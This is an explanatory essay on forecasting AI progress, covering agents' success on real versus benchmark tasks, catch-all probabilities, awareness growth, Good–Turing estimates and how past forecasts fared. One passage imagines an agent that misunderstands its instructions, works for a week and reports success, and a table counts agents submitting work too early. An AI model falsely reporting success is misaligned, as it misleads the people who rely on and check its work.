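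Epoch AI tested six leading models on real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two were at the top of its capabilities index.

### OpenAI's records of its own work

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives estimates from OpenAI's November report of how often agents complete the tasks that OpenAI researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

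These figures give another rough test of the constant rate. The second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first, so under a constant rate its success rate should be the square of the first group's, or about 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual figures were 13% and 35%. As in Hamilton's analysis, success falls more slowly with length than a constant rate predicts. But part of the difference could come from how researchers choose tasks, since they may give an agent an eight-hour job only when they expect it to cope.

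Those choices also make the rise since March harder to explain. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during that period, so better models and better decisions about what to delegate could both have contributed.

The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference, a gap of 54 percentage points. Doubling the length of a task lowered October's success rate by 11 points.

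Many of the successes in OpenAI's earlier figures also depended on people. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Those may well include some of the messiest work, in which case the real success rate would be lower.

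### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these records to argue that time horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's time horizons, which gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 177 times his estimate of about 9 minutes for Google. Using benchmark estimates for the same models as in the companies' data gives the lower ratios mentioned earlier, 33 and 41.

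Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers tend to leave out the messiness of real work because they need tasks a computer can mark. He adds that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

One of the three objections he considers is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, and converting its scores into hours does add uncertainty. But METR's direct measurements lead to a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which is still 40 times as long as 12 minutes.

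Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so outsiders can't check this. Such a lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the two companies' work with the best models available, but it would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which allow for the models involved.

The strongest of his three objections is that some real tasks may be impossible. METR checked that a person could complete every task in its original set, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible and that Ord's formula holds for the rest. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones. This shortens its measured 80% horizon by about three quarters, but its 50% horizon by only about one quarter.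 If 20% of requests are impossible, no agent can succeed at more than 80% of all requests, however short the tasks are.

The gap at a 50% success rate is therefore more informative. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon was probably around two and a half hours. METR's figure for recent models is about 40 hours, a 16-fold gap that is still large but much smaller than the 133-fold one.

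Part of the remaining gap may depend on whose working time the figures measure. METR times skilled people who are new to the material. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's code, two and a half of their hours could equal about 12 to 45 hours on METR's scale, a range that includes a work week.

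Even so, Naam is right to warn that a company will expect far too much if it takes a "one-week horizon" to mean a week of its own employees' work. His claim that the gap is widening has weaker support. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could manage at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless the change in the mix of tasks explains the improvement. METR's trend implies nearly a fourfold increase over the same period, but OpenAI's two groups of tasks are too broad to show whether the increase on real work was smaller than that.

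### Longer tasks and new kinds of failure

The length of checkable task that agents will complete is the easiest part to predict, although forecasts of when they will reach a given length can be off by years. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a 50% horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from its November 2026 level of 40 hours, models would reach one month in mid-2027. Forecasters tracked the right quantity and correctly expected it to grow, but underestimated how fast.

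Reliability on messy work is harder to predict, because researchers disagree even about its present level. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates had risen about as fast on their messier tasks as on their tidier ones, which suggests that reliability on messy work is lower but still improving. But that comparison covered only 2023 and 2024, and even their messier tasks were much tidier than most research.

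The kind of failure is the hardest thing to predict. Kwa and colleagues sorted two models' failed runs by what went wrong.

| What went wrong | GPT-4, November 2023 version | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up or submitted work too early | 8 | 16 |
| Made an error in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
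| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

In about a year, the older model's most common failure nearly disappeared and another took its place. The newer model's failures were on harder tasks, which may explain part of the change. Nobody could have predicted the newer model's mix of failures from the older model's, and a time horizon gives no information about either. By 2026, OpenAI researchers in interviews summarised by The Rundown AI were complaining about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop", which don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

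For a user, the kind of failure can matter more than how often it happens. An agent that stops after ten minutes with an error message wastes ten minutes. It may do far more damage if it misunderstands its instructions, works for the equivalent of a week and reports success, because someone has to discover the mistake and undo everything that depended on it. Ord's formula and METR's curve count each of these as one failure.

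## Reasoning about possibilities that nobody has listed

The table of agents' failed runs ends with a row for "other", which contains one run for each model. The researchers could count these runs because they were already finished, but a forecaster has to decide how much probability to give "other" without knowing what is in it. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people usually give it far too little.

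### The car that wouldn't start

Engineers use a *fault tree*, a branching diagram, to trace a failure back to its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. They gave college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. One group saw six named causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that were each missing three of the named causes. Each student imagined 100 trips that began late because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many were due to each branch. The instructions warned that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

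Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't make cars more reliable, so students shown a short tree should have moved the missing causes' share to "all other problems". The table shows the average answers for one of the short trees, from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The last column rescales the full-tree answers as if the three missing causes never occurred. Each remaining figure is divided by 0.611, the remaining branches' total share in the full tree.

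| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Short tree (29 students) | Full tree, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |

The share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. The students answered almost exactly as if starting systems, ignition systems and mischief never caused any trouble. They gave nearly all of the missing share to the causes still listed, attributing 43% of delays to the battery instead of 26%. An incomplete list therefore leads people to overlook the causes it omits and overrate the rest.

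With the other short tree, "all other problems" should have reached 61.1% but reached only 22.7%. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, made the same mistake. Those who saw the tree in the table gave "all other problems" 21.5%, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the share they should have moved to "all other problems", and the students moved only 16%. However, the groups of mechanics were small, with 13 in one and 16 in the other. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less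 biased but still didn't adjust fully.

The students may have assumed that the tree included the most common causes, which would be sensible for a diagram in a car manual. That could explain part of the result, but it is a weak explanation for the mechanics' answers, since they presumably repaired ignition systems every week.

### Why naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). Ordinary probability theory assigns probabilities to events, so it makes no difference how someone describes an event. Tversky and Koehler suggested that people judge descriptions instead. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

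P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. The main assumption is that splitting H into specific cases, H₁ to Hₙ, generally increases its support:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ).

"Everything else" is about as unspecific as a description can be, so it gets little support.

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) describes a study in which 59 junior hospital doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two infections. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although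 together these covered the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. In the terms of the formula, naming three more diagnoses raised the support for everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy from equal to the support for those two (50 to 50) to 2.2 times as much (69 to 31).

The longer list may have reminded some doctors of appendicitis, but the effect also occurs when there is nothing to remember. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 experienced doctors and asked each for the probability of one outcome. The average was 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These outcomes cover every case without overlapping, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 164% because the doctors tended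 to overrate the outcome they were asked about.

Another possible reason is that asking about a diagnosis suggests that it is plausible. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this explains everything. They asked some medical students for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and others for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Both outcomes are equally specific, so neither was overestimated at the other's expense.

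Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced staff at large accounting firms judged a hypothesis about a client more than twice as likely after the researchers split it into four equivalent parts. The effect can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students the same case of fever and headache and asked whether they would order a brain scan. 20% said yes when the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

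Longer lists don't always raise the total probability people assign, however. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that an animal-loving girl hated some types of pets. The average answer was 56.2% when the questions included no example and 57.3% when they included a typical one, such as tarantulas. It fell to 44.6% with an atypical example, such as horses, although "horses or some other types of pets" covers the same cases as "some types of pets". People seem to think of a category in terms of its typical members, so an atypical example makes the whole category seem less likely.

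So a forecaster can't correct the problem just by writing a longer list. If ten experts each estimate the chance of a different cause of an AI breakthrough, their estimates may add up to far too much, like the 164% total for the heart patient. If the extra entries are far-fetched, readers may take the whole catch-all less seriously. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, rather than one specific possibility with an unspecified remainder. This helps with possibilities that people know about but haven't written down, though not with those nobody knows about, such as a diagnosis that no doctor has heard of.

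### Updating beliefs when the list itself changes

*Bayesian* reasoning treats a person's beliefs as probabilities that add up to 1. If someone learns that a listed proposition A is true, the rule of *conditionalisation* gives the new probability of any other proposition B as

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Suppose an analyst is explaining why an AI agent has suddenly improved, and assigns a probability of 50% to a new tool, 30% to a longer context window and 20% to a better prompt. The analyst then learns that the prompt hasn't changed. Conditionalising on this raises the other two probabilities to 62.5% and 37.5%, still in the ratio of 5 to 3. But if the real cause is a new training method that the analyst has never thought of, conditionalisation will never give it any probability, because the rule only redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list.

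Philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility *awareness growth*. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for it that keeps the old ratios intact. For any two possibilities A and B that exclude each other and were already on the list,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. If a colleague mentions the training method and the analyst gives it 40%, the tool, the context window and the prompt share the remaining 60% in their old proportions and fall to 30%, 18% and 12%.

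The analyst has to get the 40% from somewhere other than the rule, such as records of how often new training methods have caused similar jumps. The rule also gives no warning before the discovery. The students with the short fault tree had the ratios between battery, fuel and engine almost right. If someone had shown them the missing branches and their total, the rule would have corrected their answers almost perfectly. Until then, they would have kept believing that batteries cause 43% of delays.

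#### Paying for the new hypothesis from the catch-all

Another approach is to include a catch-all for unlisted causes from the start. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that a new hypothesis should take its probability from the catch-all, leaving the probabilities of the named hypotheses unchanged. If the analyst had set aside 10% for other causes, the training method could take 6%, leaving 4% for later discoveries. But it could never get more than 10%, however plausible it looked, and each discovery would leave less for the next.

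It is also unclear how evidence should change a catch-all. Suppose that it starts at 10%, and that an observation has only a 5% chance of occurring if one of the named causes is at work. By Bayes' rule, the catch-all's new probability is

0.1 × L / (0.1 × L + 0.9 × 0.05),

where L is the chance of the observation if the cause is something nobody has thought of. If L is 5%, the catch-all stays at 10%. If L is 50%, it rises to 53%. Choosing between these numbers requires knowing how likely an unknown cause is to produce a particular result, which nobody can calculate. The calculation still shows when to be suspicious. If every named explanation fits the evidence badly, the list is more likely to be incomplete.

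#### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept that keeping the ratios is reasonable in the special cases its defenders describe, but deny that rationality always requires it. In their example, someone wondering what film a local cinema will show has considered French and German films, and thrillers and comedies. The person may then *expand* the list by remembering that the film could be a drama, or *refine* it by realising that the language could be easy or difficult, which splits each old possibility in two. In both cases, reverse Bayesianism requires the relative chances of French and German to stay the same.

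A few invented numbers show how a refinement could reasonably change the old ratios. Suppose that the person thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. After thinking about difficulty for the first time, the person realises that this cinema mostly shows films in easy language, perhaps 80% of the time. Thrillers might make up 70% of the easy films but only 30% of the difficult ones. The chance of a thriller is then

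0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%,

and the ratio of thrillers to comedies has changed from 1 to about 1.6. The new distinction connected things the person already knew. Similarly, an analyst who learns that developers can train models to reason at length may decide that longer context windows matter more than tools, because long reasoning fills them.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that a new possibility can change how a person understands the old ones, so no clear boundary separates the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to related counterexamples by splitting the process into two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities, then extends the old probabilities to the new set. This may save a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second stage, but much of the difficulty moves to the first.

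#### New links between familiar things

People can miss a possibility even when they know about everything it involves. Karni and Vierø recount that French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, which gave mosquitoes a place to breed. The doctors knew about the water, the insects and yellow fever, but did not know how they were connected. Slovic and colleagues report that a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. An engineer could have listed all five systems and still missed the possibility of losing them together.

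Karni and Vierø's model shows how quickly such combinations multiply. Each possible state of the world specifies what every available action would lead to, so f actions and c possible consequences give c^f states. Two actions and two consequences give 4 states, and a third consequence raises the number to 9. Ten of each give 10 billion states, and an eleventh consequence raises the number to about 26 billion, more than 60% of which include the new consequence for at least one action. Those states may be improbable, but adding one item to a list can still require much more rethinking than the length of the list suggests.

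### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals. This works only if the true theory, or something close to it, is among those they consider. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that, for fundamental theories, scientists have often not met this condition. They repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, and later scientists adopted another that had fitted the same evidence about as well but had not occurred to anyone at the time. Stanford calls this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*.

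One of Stanford's main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that cells throughout the body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass on the parents' characteristics. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same line of inherited material. He would not have needed any new equipment to think of this.

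According to an older argument, the *pessimistic induction*, many successful theories turned out to be false, so present ones probably will too. Defenders of science can reply that today's theories are much better than those of the past. Stanford's argument is about the theorists. Even if today's scientists have better theories, Stanford sees little reason to think that they are better than their predecessors at imagining all the alternatives.

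Michael Devitt replies that methods have improved, and that better instruments and experiments help scientists discover alternatives as well as test them. Ludwig Fahrbach points to the growth of science. If scientific output doubles every 20 years, about half of all the work ever done dates from the past 20 years and seven-eighths from the past 60. Most of Stanford's examples are from the nineteenth century, so they may come from a small and unrepresentative part of the record. Stanford answers that modern science may be worse at producing radical alternatives, because peer review and competition for grants favour safe projects.

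Anjan Chakravartty instead asks how much harm an unconceived alternative does. A new theory often keeps the parts of the old one that made it successful. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, although Newton never conceived of relativity. This is probably the most useful reply for a forecaster, because it implies that an omission doesn't undermine every prediction. Predictions are safest in conditions that people have already tested.

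 A jump in AI capability, unfortunately, is by definition a move outside those conditions.

Stanford's argument also concerns theories about things that nobody can observe directly, such as genes in Darwin's time. Engineers who list causes of AI progress are in a better position, because they can build a system and see whether it improves. But thousands of researchers are trying to invent causes that aren't on anyone's list. The growth in research that reassures Fahrbach about physics may therefore make a list of AI techniques outdated sooner.

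### Counting the kinds that have appeared only once

History may show that lists are often incomplete, but a forecaster needs a number. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953. Suppose that someone has made N observations and sorted them into kinds, and that n₁ of the kinds have appeared exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

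P(new) ≈ n₁ / N.

The reason is that any one of the N observations would have been new to someone who had seen all the others only if its kind appears once in the whole collection. This is true of n₁ of the observations, so a share n₁/N of them would have been new. The next observation should have about the same chance of being new.

The statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied this kind of reasoning to Shakespeare. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 14,376 appear only once, so about 1.6% of the words in a newly found work should be ones he uses nowhere else. In 1985, a scholar attributed a rediscovered poem of 429 words to Shakespeare, though scholars still dispute who wrote it. The estimate implied about seven new words, which is close to the nine in the poem.

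Now take some invented numbers for AI. An analyst collects 100 sudden improvements and sorts them by main cause.

| Main cause (invented data) | Number of improvements |
|---|---|
| More training compute | 30 |
| New tools | 22 |
| Better scaffolds | 18 |
| Better training data | 12 |
| Longer context windows | 6 |
| Three causes that appear twice each | 6 |
| Six causes that appear once each | 6 |

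The chance that the next improvement has a new kind of cause is about 6/100, or 6%. Over the next ten improvements, the chance of at least one new cause is about 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. The estimate has a typical error of roughly

√(n₁ + 2n₂) / N,

where n₂ is the number of kinds that appear twice. Here that is √12/100, or about 3.5 percentage points, so the data hardly distinguish a 3% chance from a 9% one.

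The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the cases, because causes of AI progress lack the fairly clear boundaries that Shakespeare's words have. If the analyst groups four of the six rare causes as "new training methods", that category has four cases, only two causes appear once, and the estimate falls to 2%. If the analyst treats every improvement as unique, the estimate rises to 100%.

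#### Why a changing technology breaks the estimate

The formula assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, but AI developers keep changing the source by inventing new methods. Suppose that 100 improvements had ten causes, each of which appears ten times. No cause appears only once, so the formula gives a zero chance that the next improvement will have a new cause. If a laboratory then invents a method that produces a fifth of all later improvements, the true chance is 20%.

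The estimate also ignores the order of events, so it would be 6% whether the six rare causes in the invented data all appeared among the first ten improvements or all among the last ten. The first case would suggest that new causes are becoming less frequent, while the second would suggest that something has changed and that another new cause will appear soon.

The independence assumption also fails, because laboratories copy one another. If four competitors quickly adopt each of the six rare techniques and get similar gains, each technique appears five times instead of once. The estimate then falls to zero when new techniques are spreading fastest.

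An analyst can partly allow for this by counting each invention once, however many companies adopt it, and by giving recent years more weight. But using only recent cases leaves a smaller sample, which makes the error larger. Data from the old source, however plentiful, also can't show what someone will add to that source next.

### Estimating the catch-all from past surprises

The past rate of surprises is most useful when there are many similar cases and a clear definition of failure. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills. Suppose an engineer adds up the risks from every known cause for a new dam and gets 1 in 1,000. If the dam is typical, the record suggests that the engineer has missed about 0.23 percentage points of risk, or 70% of the dam's total risk. Some of that may come from underestimating the known causes, but the engineer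 can tell that the estimate is too low without knowing what is missing.

For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a collection of old, dated lists of possible causes. An analyst could check how often these lists omitted the main cause of the next big improvement. If two lists out of eight omitted it, to use invented numbers again, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next list a (2 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 30%, chance of doing the same. With only eight cases, though, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 3% to 65%.

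The analyst would also have to decide what counts as missing. The 2023 and 2024 lists, for example, didn't include trained reasoning as a single item, although they included most of its ingredients. Only a strict judge would count that as a failure. With eight lists, one such decision changes the estimate by ten percentage points, so judges should agree on the rules before they look at the results.

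Studies of overconfidence offer another rough guide. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some unknown quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time. In the experiments that Slovic and colleagues review, it fell outside 20% to 50% of the time. Experts can do just as badly. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did. These figures don't transfer directly, because the people were estimating quantities rather than completing lists. Still, someone who feels 98% sure that a list is complete should probably reserve much more than 2% for the catch-all.

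How much probability a forecaster should reserve for unlisted possibilities likely depends on the field. *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, points out that people seem to learn which situations are likely to bring possibilities they hadn't considered, even though each one surprises them. A traveller expects more surprises in an unfamiliar country than at home. By the same reasoning, a forecaster should reserve more for a new training method that few people have tried than for a slightly longer context window.

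Even a good estimate of how often surprises occur doesn't show how much they matter. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. Such a person needs both a probability of making a discovery and a value for whatever it turns out to be. Past surprises can give a rough figure for the probability but at best an average for the value, and a single discovery much larger than any before it would make that average useless.

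## How forecasts built from named causes have fared

Several people have published dated forecasts built on a list of causes, and some are now old enough to score. Such a forecast can fail because the list omits a cause, or because the forecaster names the right causes but misjudges how much they will add. The forecaster can also predict a test score correctly but misjudge what a model with that score can do outside the test.

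### Four drivers that kept working

In a March 2025 article, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd based this on four drivers of progress: pretraining (the first, largest round of training), reinforcement learning, test-time compute (also called inference compute) and agent scaffolding. Todd expected all four to keep working through 2028. In October 2026, Todd reported that all four had kept working so far, but that about half of the 2025 article's predictions for the end of 2026 had been too low (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd, 2026).

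Todd had also made formal forecasts in August 2025 for LEAP, a panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, the public, and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Todd forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

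Todd gives two main reasons for the low numbers. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread what a small gain on a hard test means. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

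That rule can't hold near the top of a test, where no score can double. Logits, the unit used earlier for agents' ability, work at both ends of the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is about 0.7 logits, as is a rise from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 67%. Todd's two FrontierMath forecasts imply a gain of 4.2 logits over four years. The models rose from 40% to 94%, a gain of 3.2 logits, in about nine months, roughly four times the forecast rate.

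Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within the stated range, and two were much too low. Todd expected an 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9, while most of the panel expected about 3 hours. In October, Todd's forecast seemed to be on track.

Like most forecasters, Todd also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The forecast was right because employers and customers take time to change how they work. That delay isn't one of the four drivers, so the success is a slight problem for the method. Todd badly underestimated the models, and would probably have underestimated their economic effects too if those effects closely followed the models' capabilities.

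### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the record would reach slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up recently, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

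Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and on 5 March Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The estimate alone could hardly justify that judgment, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The data were compatible with almost no progress since Opus 4.5, and also with a horizon already beyond anything Cotra had thought likely for the whole year.

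Cotra relied more on the individual tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also followed very precise instructions to write a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. With ten months to go, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

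METR's November figure was about 40 hours, or one work week. Two more months of growth at its latest rate would raise that to only about 60 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the January median looks too low and the March guess too high. The upper end of the original range was about right.

A correction in the other direction did worse. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, appeared after GPT-5 had disappointed people who expected a leap. Its writer noted that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, but thought this might reflect a one-time bump from OpenAI's o3 model. The writer forecast a doubling time of about 170 days and a two-week horizon around the start of 2028, and lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start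 of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Two working weeks is 80 hours, double METR's November figure, so at the current pace models would reach that horizon in early 2027.

Todd, Cotra and the Redwood writer were all unsure whether progress had jumped once or had become permanently faster, and each chose a number in between. This was a known unknown, because they knew what had caused the change and had asked the right question about it. But their lists of causes didn't help them answer that question.

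The wider LEAP panel had less excuse, because by spring 2026 the faster trend was about two years old. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. The survey opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, METR's November figure implies that models have already reached an 80% horizon of eight hours.

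### When the benchmark forecasts were good

Forecasts of test scores aren't always too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates a survey in which 421 people predicted the best results AI would have achieved by the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

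| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Many of the people behind the seemingly almost perfect FrontierMath forecast answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which scored 24% in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement. Forecasters did well only after the new cause had shown up in the data, having underestimated its size beforehand.

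Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. That makes sense if the two groups disagree less about scores than about their consequences. Forecasts on questions other than benchmarks were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, but the rating could also rise if models gave meaningful help to people with basic training.

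The best-known forecast that ran too fast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. It centers on a single cause that Todd's four drivers leave out, AI speeding up AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. They had also overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers at the start of that year.

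By November 2026, that last point had reversed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up METR attributed to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters had named the cause correctly from the start, but in less than a year their estimate of its size went from too high to too low.

### A famous problem, expected around 2054

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes equations came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

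*AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists other results on the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the Navier–Stokes problem with and without an outside force, and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the big news in mid-2025 was that AI had matched the world's best secondary-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about 16 months later.

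Researchers' median dates had been unstable before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey in the same series, reported a median date for machines that outperform people at every task that was 13 years earlier than the median from a year before. Surveys like this also don't ask respondents to build their answers from causes, so the 2054 figure is a better test of researchers' intuition than of decomposition.

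Todd's forecast is a fairer test, since it came from someone with a list of named causes. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. Todd underestimated how fast FrontierMath scores would rise, and also expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Much of that gap did not exist, or at least did not last long.

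In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he broke down a similar question for LEAP. The question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognized the solution. Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and then general acceptance among mathematicians, so Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

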